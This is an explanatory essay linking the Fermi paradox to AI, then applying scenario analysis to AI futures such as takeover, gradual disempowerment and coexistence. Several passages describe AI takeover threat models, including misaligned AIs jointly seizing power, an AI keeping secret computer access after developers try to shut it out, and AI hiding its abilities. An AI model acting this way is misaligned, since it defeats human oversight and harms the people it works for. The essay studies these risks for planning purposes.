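Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, which is puzzling because the Galaxy is so old. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross it in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly raised it over lunch in 1950. Some proposed answers involve a Great Filter, a step between lifeless matter and an expanding civilisation that almost nothing gets past. The filter could be behind us,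 for instance if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us. Some writers have suggested that AI is a filter ahead of us.

### Postbiological civilisations

Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argues that most old intelligence is probably no longer biological. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) summarises his "Intelligence Principle", which holds that a technical culture will keep evolving to increase its knowledge. A long-lived species may eventually do this by moving from brains to machines. The paper also cites an estimate that the median age of other civilisations is about 1.7 billion years. If it takes only a few centuries to get from radio to thinking machines, almost any civilisation that old has had time to make the change.

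The estimate of age assumes that civilisations last for billions of years, but nobody knows whether they do. Even if most civilisations die young, machines could still be more common than biological civilisations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 civilisations are each biological for 1,000 years. Then 99 die out, and in the other one, machines take over and survive for a million years. The biological civilisations exist for a combined 100,000 years and the machines for a million, so someone who looked at a random time would be ten times as likely to find the machines.

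De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, examined this trade-off with two versions of the Drake equation, one for biological intelligence and one for artificial intelligence. The equation estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy by multiplying seven factors. Calculations of this kind go back at least to 1913, according to the review *SETI in 2020* (2021).

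| Factor | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Stars formed each year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of those planets that develop life | Median 0.13, but sometimes almost zero |
| Share of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that can communicate between stars, or build an AI that can | Biological 0.01 to 1, artificial 0.0001 to 1 |
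| Years that the intelligence lasts | 100 to 10 billion, with a median of 1,000 for biological and 1 million for artificial |

The range for AI is lower because De Visscher assumed that building it is a second hurdle, as hard as learning to communicate between stars. A computer drew random values for the factors 100,000 times. De Visscher counted a kind of intelligence as present in the Galaxy in each draw where its N exceeded 1.

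| Case | Artificial present | Only biological present | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Biological intelligence lasts as long as artificial | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence has a median lifetime of 100 million years | 75% | 3% | 22% |

In all three cases, more than 99% of draws had artificial intelligence somewhere in the observable universe. De Visscher also tried making the origin of life extremely unlikely. This left about 95% of galaxies empty, but artificial intelligence was still the more likely kind in the rest.

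These results depend heavily on how De Visscher scored them. He counts a galaxy with both kinds of intelligence as dominated by AI, however many biological civilisations it has. In the second case, the median number of biological civilisations is 68 and the median number of artificial ones is below one. If mixed galaxies counted as biological instead, more than half of the draws would be classed as biological. De Visscher defends his rule by arguing that machines would spread through space much faster than living things. That is plausible, but it means that much of the apparent AI dominance is built into the scoring.

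He explains the silence by supposing that the machines are all around us but not interested in us. They would use resources so efficiently that no stray signals reached Earth, and machine civilisations would merge when they met, so no rogue would remain to reveal the others. This explanation works only if every machine civilisation behaves this way, and the equation gives no reason to think that any would.

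### Whether AI explains the silence

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI ends almost all technical civilisations within 100 to 200 years. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers with an engineered virus. Settling several planets would improve a species' chance of survival, but Garrett expects AI to arrive first because computing advances faster than spaceflight.

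Garrett multiplies the astronomical factors in the Drake equation to get about 0.1, and takes an optimistic 0.1 for the biological ones. The number of civilisations in the Galaxy at a time is then N = 0.01 × L, where L is a civilisation's lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations, which is consistent with the failure to find any.

The silence is equally consistent with long-lived civilisations if intelligent life is rare. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the biological factors. If those factors multiplied to one in a million, an average of only 0.1 civilisations would exist at any time, even if each lasted a million years. The lifetime estimate of 100 to 200 years therefore comes from Garrett's expectations about AI, and the silence does little to confirm it.

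The standard reply to such proposals is that an AI that kills its makers would outlive them. The LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") quotes Robin Hanson's remark that the disaster that stops civilisations can't be a hostile super-AI "because that should be visible". The machines could spread through the Galaxy at least as easily as their makers. Garrett considers postbiological civilisations especially well suited to space travel, so his filter has to stop them too.

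A nuclear war that destroyed the computers along with the people would explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. So would machines that broke down soon after their makers died, or that cared only about some internal reward and never left home. A takeover that led to a growing machine economy would not explain it, and neither would gradual disempowerment or succession. Refusal would explain it only if nearly every civilisation refused to build artificial minds and also stayed at home.

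One objection to the reply is that we might not see the machines coming. If they crossed the Galaxy's 100,000 light years at 99.9% of the speed of light, they would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from their departure. Anyone able to wonder about the silence would almost certainly live somewhere the machines had not reached and see no sign of them. The usual answer is that the machines' absence from Earth is also evidence that they are rare. Many stars in the Galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun, so if fast-spreading machines were common, some should have reached Earth before humans evolved.

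In *Blink and you'll miss it*, published a year after his first proposal, Garrett (2025) suggests instead that civilisations may be numerous and long-lived but detectable only briefly, because they soon replace any technology we know how to look for. He assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which takes about 20 doublings. A civilisation is then detectable for about 2,000 years if its technology doubles in power every 100 years, about 100 years if it doubles every five years, and about 20 years if it doubles every year.

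On these figures, a slow civilisation is 100 times as likely to be visible at any moment as the fastest one. Garrett points out that searches would therefore tend to find slow growers, including societies that had deliberately limited their technology. The first alien civilisation we detect might be one that refused AI, even if very few do.

The second proposal doesn't explain why nobody has settled the Solar System, since even a civilisation whose signals we can't recognise might want the materials here. Garrett acknowledges that long-lasting beacons or heat from giant structures could keep a civilisation visible for longer. Both of his proposals are consistent with the fact that we have detected no other civilisations, although civilisations end early in one and may last for aeons in the other.

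### Quiet machines and empty cradles

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev (2026) argues that a civilisation's machines would spread, but quietly. Ivliev imagines a civilisation whose AI can build and repair industry away from its home planet with little help from living beings. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre in nine hours at Earth's distance from the Sun. By launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, the civilisation could send one to every star within 100 light years. If each probe that arrived built two or three more from local materials, there could be millions of outposts within a few million years.

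Ivliev thinks this would be worth doing as insurance, because backups around other stars would preserve knowledge, and perhaps stored genomes, if a disaster struck home. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov has argued that rational AIs would see no point in a galactic empire. Ivliev agrees, but he doesn't think this rules out backups. He underrates the risk that an outpost 100 light years away could become a rival. He wants the founders to be able to shut down any outpost, but an order would take a century to arrive and the outpost might not obey.

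Ivliev does not think the machines are here, even if they are quiet. He reasons that a single old civilisation could have filled our neighbourhood with probes, but nobody has found a probe, so old civilisations with this ability probably never arose within reach of us. In his account, quiet machines explain why we see no galactic empires, but he still needs a filter to explain why we have found no probes.

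His idea is at least partly testable. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for small artefacts. Ellery suggests looking on the Moon for unusual isotope ratios left by nuclear reactors that probes may have built. Nobody has searched these places thoroughly, so the failure to find a probe is weaker evidence than Ivliev suggests.

The other proposal, in Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026), is that intelligent species die out, without any disaster, because they stop having enough children. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. Dougan projects a fall to 1.35 in the 2200s, which would leave about 10 million people by 2550 and 10,000 by about 3000. He expects the same decline in alien species, because any species that builds a civilisation will probably have few predators,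 good medicine, contraception and more attractive things to do than raise children.

The projection depends on fertility staying low in every group for a thousand years. Suppose that 1% of people belong to communities that double each generation and everyone else's numbers halve. The communities would be a majority within four generations, and the total population would pass its original level by the seventh. This assumes that most of the children stay and raise large families, which they may not. But Dougan's filter would work only if such groups failed on every inhabited planet.

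Dougan accepts that machines might carry on without their makers, but argues that they will never be conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working when the last of their makers dies. He treats the silence as evidence for this, because he thinks conscious machines would have colonised the Galaxy. But a probe doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, any more than a bacterium does, and a machine can keep following instructions long after its makers have died. A species that dwindled over a thousand years would have plenty of time to give those instructions.

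### Selection by expansion

Any explanation of why we see no signs of other civilisations has to cover nearly all of them, because a single exception could settle more systems than all the rest combined. If 99 civilisations out of 100 stay in their home systems and the other settles a million, that one holds more than 99.99% of all settled systems.

If machines run the expanding civilisation and living beings run the others, 99% of civilisations are biological while nearly all settled space belongs to machines. The goals that prevail in space would also be those of whoever chose to expand, whether or not those goals were good or common. Assadi describes the same process, on a much smaller scale, in the spread of farming. A civilisation that refuses to build AI decides its own future, but it has little effect on what fills the Galaxy unless it can stop others.

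Expansion might also be dangerous. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) considers the possibility that selection on a cosmic scale tends to wipe out species that advertise themselves, leaving mostly discreet survivors. This would favour civilisations that don't expand over one that does, but only if whatever destroyed conspicuous species could catch the expanding one early enough.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how alien civilisations expand. In the model, "grabby" aliens spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until other grabby aliens displace them. The model doesn't specify whether grabby aliens are machines.

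Hanson and colleagues start from the idea that life must pass several hard steps to become advanced, each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n such steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, life is 64 times as likely to pass them all on a planet that stays habitable for twice as long. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life would appear later than us, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

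Grabby aliens would explain why humans are so early, because they would eventually take all the available space and leave nowhere for later civilisations to arise. If they spread slowly, we would probably see large regions that they had changed. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that they spread at a large fraction of the speed of light. They estimate that grabby aliens already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that each grabby civilisation will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They also estimate that we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

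If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, the model also implies that either civilisations at our stage are very rare or almost none of them go on to expand. For even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy, the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming grabby has to be below about one in 10,000. At one in 100, as in the example above, there would be only about one quiet civilisation for every hundred galaxies.

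These estimates come from very little data. Hanson and colleagues estimate how often grabby civilisations appear from a single data point, the present date, which they treat as typical of when such civilisations begin. Our early arrival is not puzzling if planets around small stars are mostly uninhabitable. And if Ivliev is right that machines would spread without changing how the sky looks, we can infer little about how fast they spread from the lack of visible alien regions.

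### What the silence rules out

How much we can learn from the silence depends on how many civilisations there were to see. Two extreme views are that every civilisation that builds AI turns into machines that expand visibly, and that none does. If there was a 1% chance that another civilisation had arisen near enough and early enough for us to see its machines, we should expect silence 99% of the time on the first view and always on the second, so the silence would barely help us choose between them. If the chance was 90%, silence would be ten times as likely on the second view as on the first.

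Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. De Visscher notes that published results from the Drake equation differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. He also cites a 2018 study by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, in which about 30% of the combinations of values found in the literature left humanity alone in the Galaxy. The silence is strong evidence only against the claim that old civilisations are common nearby and often expand where we can see them. We cannot tell from it whether the civilisations that fail to expand are ruled by machines, ruled by the machines' makers, or dead.

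### Replacement civilisations

How much would be lost if humanity went extinct depends partly on other civilisations. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He also thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe if nothing from Earth does.

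If both chances were exactly 50% and independent, there would be only a 25% chance that our region stayed empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lived here, not whether anyone did. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would do 75% less for the long-run future than if nobody could replace us. MacAskill also uses this figure as an example.

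The chances are probably not independent, because both replacements are likely if the step from clever mammals to civilisation is easy and unlikely if it is hard. In the extreme case, where both are certain in half of the possibilities and impossible in the rest, our region would stay empty 50% of the time. Both of MacAskill's figures are personal judgements. Aliens may well arrive if Hanson and colleagues are right, but not if we are alone in the observable universe.

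Another species is less likely to replace humanity under machine rule than after extinction alone. MacAskill expects that AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, which would leave little room for another species. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 and replacements would be just as good. Human extinction then leaves an expected value of 75 if the two 50% chances of replacement are independent, or 50 in the extreme case where they are completely linked.

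If the chances are independent, machine rule would be worse for the long run than extinction if the machines' civilisation was worth less than 75, and better if it was worth more. If the replacement civilisations were worth only 40, this threshold would fall to 30.

This comparison leaves out the people who would die, and the hundreds of millions of years before anyone replaced them. It also requires a judgement about how good a machine civilisation would be. MacAskill points out that someone who thinks such judgements are hopeless can't claim that preventing a takeover improves the distant future. That person could still want to prevent it for the sake of people alive today.

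## Using the classification in scenario analysis

Scenario analysis means describing several different futures in enough detail to test a plan against each. Companies such as Shell have long used it to plan years or decades ahead. A government considering a ban on large AI training runs could use it to examine how the ban would turn out if AI systems later tried to seize power, and if they never did.

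The simplest form of scenario analysis combines two uncertainties to produce four scenarios. The OECD (2024) did this for the global governance of AI, with safety and responsibility as one dimension and inclusion and access as the other. Both goals are met in one scenario, only one is met in each of two others, and neither is met in the worst. Because both dimensions are goals, the grid ranks the futures but explains little about how they would come about.

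### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more than two dimensions. Analysts first list the parameters that matter. The classification's three questions can serve as parameters: which minds are most capable, who makes the decisions that bind everyone, and whether the building of stronger minds is open, limited or stopped. A fourth parameter, the number of ruling powers, distinguishes a world dictator from a treaty between governments. A ruling power here means a person, government, company or machine that answers to no one else.

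Analysts then list the values each parameter can take. If the number of ruling powers can be one, few or many, the four parameters have 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 possible combinations.

The next step is to strike out combinations that contradict themselves. Checking pairs of values is quicker than checking whole futures, and these four parameters have 73 pairs. One pair is a contradiction, because there cannot be a single ruling power if no one makes binding decisions. Striking out that pair removes 12 combinations and leaves 132.

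It is safer to strike out only contradictory pairs and put a question mark beside those that merely look unlikely. "Designed AI" with "stopped" looks unlikely, because people who had built machines more capable than themselves seem likely to keep going. But the pair accounts for 12 of the 144 combinations (four answers about who rules, times three numbers of powers), and one of these is Tegmark's Gatekeeper, in which the most capable AI stops anyone from building another. An analyst who struck out the pair would discard that possibility because she had not thought of a way for it to happen.

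Finally, analysts choose a few contrasting scenarios, because 132 are too many to consider carefully. One workable rule is that any two scenarios must differ in at least two answers, as the following five outcomes do.

| Outcome | Most capable minds | Who binds everyone | Building stronger minds | Ruling powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Designed AI | Machines | Limited | One |
| Gradual disempowerment | Designed AI | No one | Open | Many |
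| Rule by a few people | Designed AI | Humans | Limited | Few |
| Lasting refusal | Unmodified humans | Humans | Stopped | Few |
| Coexistence | Designed AI | Humans and machines jointly | Limited | Many |

Designed AI leads in four of the five because it is far ahead of uploading and enhancement in 2026. Someone planning research on brain emulation would need a different selection.

### Five scenarios for policymakers

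Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to write the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*. Each scenario begins in 2025 and has two endings. The team started with 25 parameters and set aside those that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as a public backlash or job losses. Nine yes-or-no parameters remained, including whether AI agents could speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least twenty countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China, had a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI. The think tank has also published an account of the method.

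Nine such parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team removed pairs and triplets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts.

| Scenario | Main story | Two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI runs short of good data and settles into narrow uses | Cheap, useful tools spread widely, or criminals use freely available models for a wave of cyberattacks |
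| Big AI | A few companies sell very capable agents | Digital workers drive growth, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development | Progress continues under tight control, or competition starts again |
| Arms Race | The American and Chinese governments race each other | A war over Taiwan, or a long standoff |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people | AI runs a rich world and still consults humans, or it seizes power |

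The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes the last of these endings in most detail. The leading AIs are misaligned in different ways, so they negotiate and build a joint successor that represents all their goals. Because some of them still care about people, the successor spares a network of safe zones about the size of North America. By 2196 the zones hold 220 million comfortable, aimless people, while the successor has settled hundreds of star systems. In the classification, this is a takeover without extinction.

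The consistency check contained at least one error. The team ruled out a future that combined three conditions: there is no international agreement, one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The last two conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, but both can be true if it is Chinese. The team therefore discarded the case in which China has a clear lead.

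The team also left out a scenario in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale harm, because misuse matters more to policymakers and "not because it is unlikely". That is reasonable for a briefing, but anyone weighing the benefits of releasing such models would need that scenario.

The Plateau scenario has matched events least well so far. In it, progress levels off by late 2026, but AI systems improved quickly that year. Progress could still level off later.

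### A thousand years ahead

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) applies the same method to Earth a thousand years from now, to give astronomers examples of what alien technology might look like. Three parameters describe society, and they have 16 possible combinations: whether resources are scarce, who rules (one, few, all or none), and whether social life is hierarchical. Five more describe technology, including where most of it is, whether anyone plans it, and whether machines act without a human in the loop. These have 360 combinations, which makes 5,760 for all eight parameters together.

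The team scored each pair of values from 0 to 3 for consistency. Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair, which saved time but produced some mistakes, so the researchers made the final judgements. They kept social pairs that scored 2 or 3 but only those technological pairs that scored 3. This left three social and eleven technological combinations. The researchers judged 16 of the 33 ways to join them compatible and grouped these into ten scenarios. A looser standard for technology would have kept more combinations, so the number of scenarios depends partly on the scoring.

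AI is central to several of the ten scenarios. In "Deus Ex Machina", sentient machines leave Earth to build enormous structures across the solar system, and the technology they leave behind gives people plenty of everything. In "Ouroboros", oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe, and civilisation repeatedly grows and collapses. In "Out of Eden", opponents of technology restore Earth to a pristine state while its supporters live in space.

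The number of scenarios with some feature depends on how the analysts built the set, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that feature is. Only one of the ten scenarios, "Deus Ex Machina", is still growing at close to 1% a year after a thousand years, but this does not give rapid growth a one in ten chance. Haqq-Misra and colleagues make the same point about radio signals, which leak in nine of their scenarios. They note that this does not mean 90% of technological civilisations would leak them.

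The study assumes that humans have neither died out nor split into several species, so it cannot include a takeover that kills everyone. Its consistency check also removed every future in which nobody rules. As a result, "Living with the Land", a world of subsistence farming and migrating settlements, is classified as having a few rulers who hold most of the world's political power. This is another case of the Gatekeeper problem. The study also has no parameter for whether the rulers are human. "Deus Ex Machina" counts as rule by all, but it is unclear whether "all" includes the machines. Answering the first two questions of the classification would settle this.

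A follow-up paper, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, 2025), examines which of the ten scenarios upcoming space missions could detect. This comparison doesn't require probabilities for the scenarios, because it can show which kinds of technology a telescope would miss no matter how common they are.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells one story with two endings. An American company automates its own research, and in September 2027 its staff find evidence that its best model is misaligned. A memo about the problem leaks in October, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using the model. In the "Race" ending they keep using it, and AI later wipes out humanity. In the "Slowdown" ending they switch to safer models, and the committee ends up controlling a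 superintelligence. The classification would put "Race" under takeover and "Slowdown" under rule by a few people, because even in this better ending most people have little power.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years as largely right. Its errors included dating two events too late: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The dates in *AI 2027* were more tentative than its title implies. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), Kokotajlo saw roughly a 50% chance that 2027 would end without even a superhuman AI programmer, one of the story's early milestones.

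In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first year of the project's story with events and found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised this to between 70% and 90%. In the story, the committee makes its decision 30 months after the story's publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the decision would come after about 46 months, in early 2029, and at 70% to 90% it would come during 2028. These dates assume that the pace stays constant.

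The grades depend partly on what the graders thought in 2025. One item was how much AI speeds up AI research. A METR study that appeared after *AI 2027* persuaded the forecasters that their starting figure was too high. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog, the item therefore scored badly even though AI became considerably more helpful during the year. By contrast, someone involved in the grading noted in a comment at Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction.

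All of this tests how fast AI is improving, but not whether a misaligned AI would behave as the story describes or which way the committee would vote. Those two parts of the story determine which of the two endings happens.

### What experts say when asked for probabilities

None of the three studies gives its endings probabilities that a planner could use, but several surveys have asked experts for related figures.

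*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, 7 professional forecasters and 4 people with no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a human.

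The participants' median answer to "How likely is it that digital minds will ever be created?" was 73%. Their median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For 2040, the median was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, but 15% among the professional forecasters.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. But they also cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the American public gave a 50% chance that conscious AI would exist by 2050. These figures don't give the probability of any path, since conscious machines might rule people, live beside them or work for them in confinement. They matter most for succession, because they concern whether humanity's successors would experience anything.

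*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that asked more directly about these paths. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways the first outcome could happen, so the second outcome cannot be more likely.

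The nearest thing to a poll on Tegmark's scenarios is a questionnaire on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Visitors could say what kind of future with superintelligence they wanted. The answers show the preferences of people who chose to take part, not how likely they thought any scenario was.

### How lists and stories distort estimates

People tend to give a category a higher total estimate when it is split into parts. In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Caviola and Saad's survey showed a smaller effect. The median answer on whether digital minds would ever exist implies a 27% chance that they never will. When participants instead divided 100% among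 three types of first digital mind and "never", the median for "never" was 20%. Most people's two answers were within five percentage points of each other, so a minority caused much of the shift.

One explanation is that people start by giving every item on a list an equal share and then adjust too little. Suppose someone believes machine rule has a 30% chance, but her answer is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on that belief and 40% on equal shares. If the list is machine rule, human rule and extinction, she gives machine rule 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 33.3, or about 31%. If the list splits machine rule into four kinds, they are four of the six items, and her total for them rises to about 45%. This effect can distort estimates made with Tegmark's list, because the number of scenarios in each group reflects how many he thought of. A surveyor can reduce the problem by asking for the probability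 of the whole category first, then for probabilities of its parts that add up to that total.

Vivid detail has a similar effect. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked others to estimate the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

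Long scenarios contain dozens of such details. If a story has twenty steps, each with a 90% chance given the earlier steps, the whole story has only a 12% chance of happening as written. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk* tries to avoid this problem by asking participants to rank separate elements instead of complete stories, then combining the rankings in a morphological model. This prevents a good plot from swaying the rankings, but the analyst still has to work out how the elements depend on one another.

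### Choosing policies without trusted probabilities

A planner can still ask which policies would help on most paths. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, combined six uncertainties into five scenarios and left out any policy response so that officials could add their own and see what changed.

The table below does something similar for the five outcomes chosen earlier. Each entry is a rough judgement about whether the policy, if governments adopted it soon, would help people in a civilisation heading for that outcome.

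| Policy | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Rule by a few people | Lasting refusal | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspectors in AI companies and data centres | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Worldwide ban on large training runs | Helps | Helps | May harm | Helps | Harms |
| Tax on machine-owned wealth, paid to everyone | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Helps |

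Inspectors could catch an AI that hides its abilities or is secretly loyal to one person, verify a ban, and help humans and machines check that each keeps its promises to the other. They would do little about gradual disempowerment, because it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A ban would delay the first two paths, but it could leave the best existing models with whoever enforces it, and it would prevent anyone from building the AIs that coexistence requires. The tax would support people who had lost their wages, though a small ruling group might abolish it and a hostile AI would ignore it.

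The entry for a ban under lasting refusal is partly circular because that outcome already includes a ban. GO-Science avoids this by keeping policies out of its scenarios. Here the entry is useful only for asking whether the ban would hold.

Inspection is the natural place to start because it helps in four of the five outcomes. However, counting outcomes treats small and large benefits as equal, while a break-even calculation can take the stakes into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover would do 1,000 units of harm. A ban that does 50 units of harm and halves the chance of a takeover is worthwhile if that chance would otherwise be above 10%, because 0.10 × 500 = 50. Inspection that does 1 unit of harm and cuts the chance by a fifth is worthwhile above 0.5%, because 0.005 × 200 = 1.

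Carlsmith's low and high estimates of the probability of a related catastrophe were about 1% and about 40%. Inspections would be justified anywhere in that range, so a planner would not need to settle on a number. The ban would be justified in only part of the range, so people who disagree about the probability would still disagree about the ban. They could agree to set up inspections now and prepare a ban to use if the danger later looked greater.

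### Early signs

Such a plan depends on finding indicators that are much more likely on one path than on the others. Rising scores on AI tests are a poor indicator because they would occur on the way to four of the five outcomes.

| Path | Sign to watch for | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | An AI keeps secret access to computers after its developers try to shut it out | Reliable methods of reading an AI's goals repeatedly find nothing dangerous |
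| Gradual disempowerment | Workers provide a shrinking share of government revenue, and officials rarely overrule AI advice | Voters restrict AI and the restrictions last |
| Rule by a few people | One developer gets more than a year ahead, or military AI must obey one leader even when an order is illegal | Several developers stay close together, and courts limit military AI |
| Lasting refusal | American and Chinese inspectors enter each other's data centres | The largest training runs keep growing |
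| Coexistence | Courts enforce contracts between humans and AIs, and humans keep a steady share of wealth | Machine-owned wealth grows much faster than human wealth |

Suppose workers' share of revenue fell below half within twenty years on 80% of paths to gradual disempowerment, but on only 20% of paths to takeover, because the takeover often happened before the share could fall that far. Someone who first thought the two outcomes equally likely, and then saw the share fall below half in that time, should consider gradual disempowerment four times as likely as takeover. These numbers are invented, but an analyst who chooses even rough ones has to explain why a sign favours one path.

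The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret. One would expect such events early on a path to takeover, but they also led companies to pause and many of their employees to call for the means to slow AI down, which is how a path to refusal might begin.

Writing down the signs of each scenario in advance, with thresholds and dates, helps because almost any news can otherwise seem to confirm the scenario an analyst already believes. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, is a good model. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also lists beforehand the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

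### Whether anyone can check a scenario for the year 3000

Nobody alive today will find out whether a thousand-year scenario was right, so the people who write one cannot learn from their mistakes. A set of scenarios that omits the real future can therefore look as convincing as one that includes it. Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that political experts forecasting even a few years ahead often did worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. Experts would probably do no better over centuries.

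In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin accepts that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI. He argues that tools for exploring it are still useful because they widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing which to aim for and which to avoid. People will have to make decisions with very long effects before forecasts improve. A government that signs or rejects a permanent ban on AI relies on some picture of the distant future, even if it only assumes that the future will resemble the present. Writing out several pictures makes that assumption easier to challenge.

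Parts of a long scenario can also be checked now. Readers can look for contradictions, compare its first years with events, and test its causal claims against history, for instance by checking whether governments that live on oil revenue neglect their citizens. A scenario that passes these tests can expose a weakness in a plan, such as a ban's failure to account for better algorithms, even if the rest of the scenario never happens. The tests cannot show how probable the scenario is over a thousand years, so Haqq-Misra and colleagues are right not to attach probabilities to theirs.
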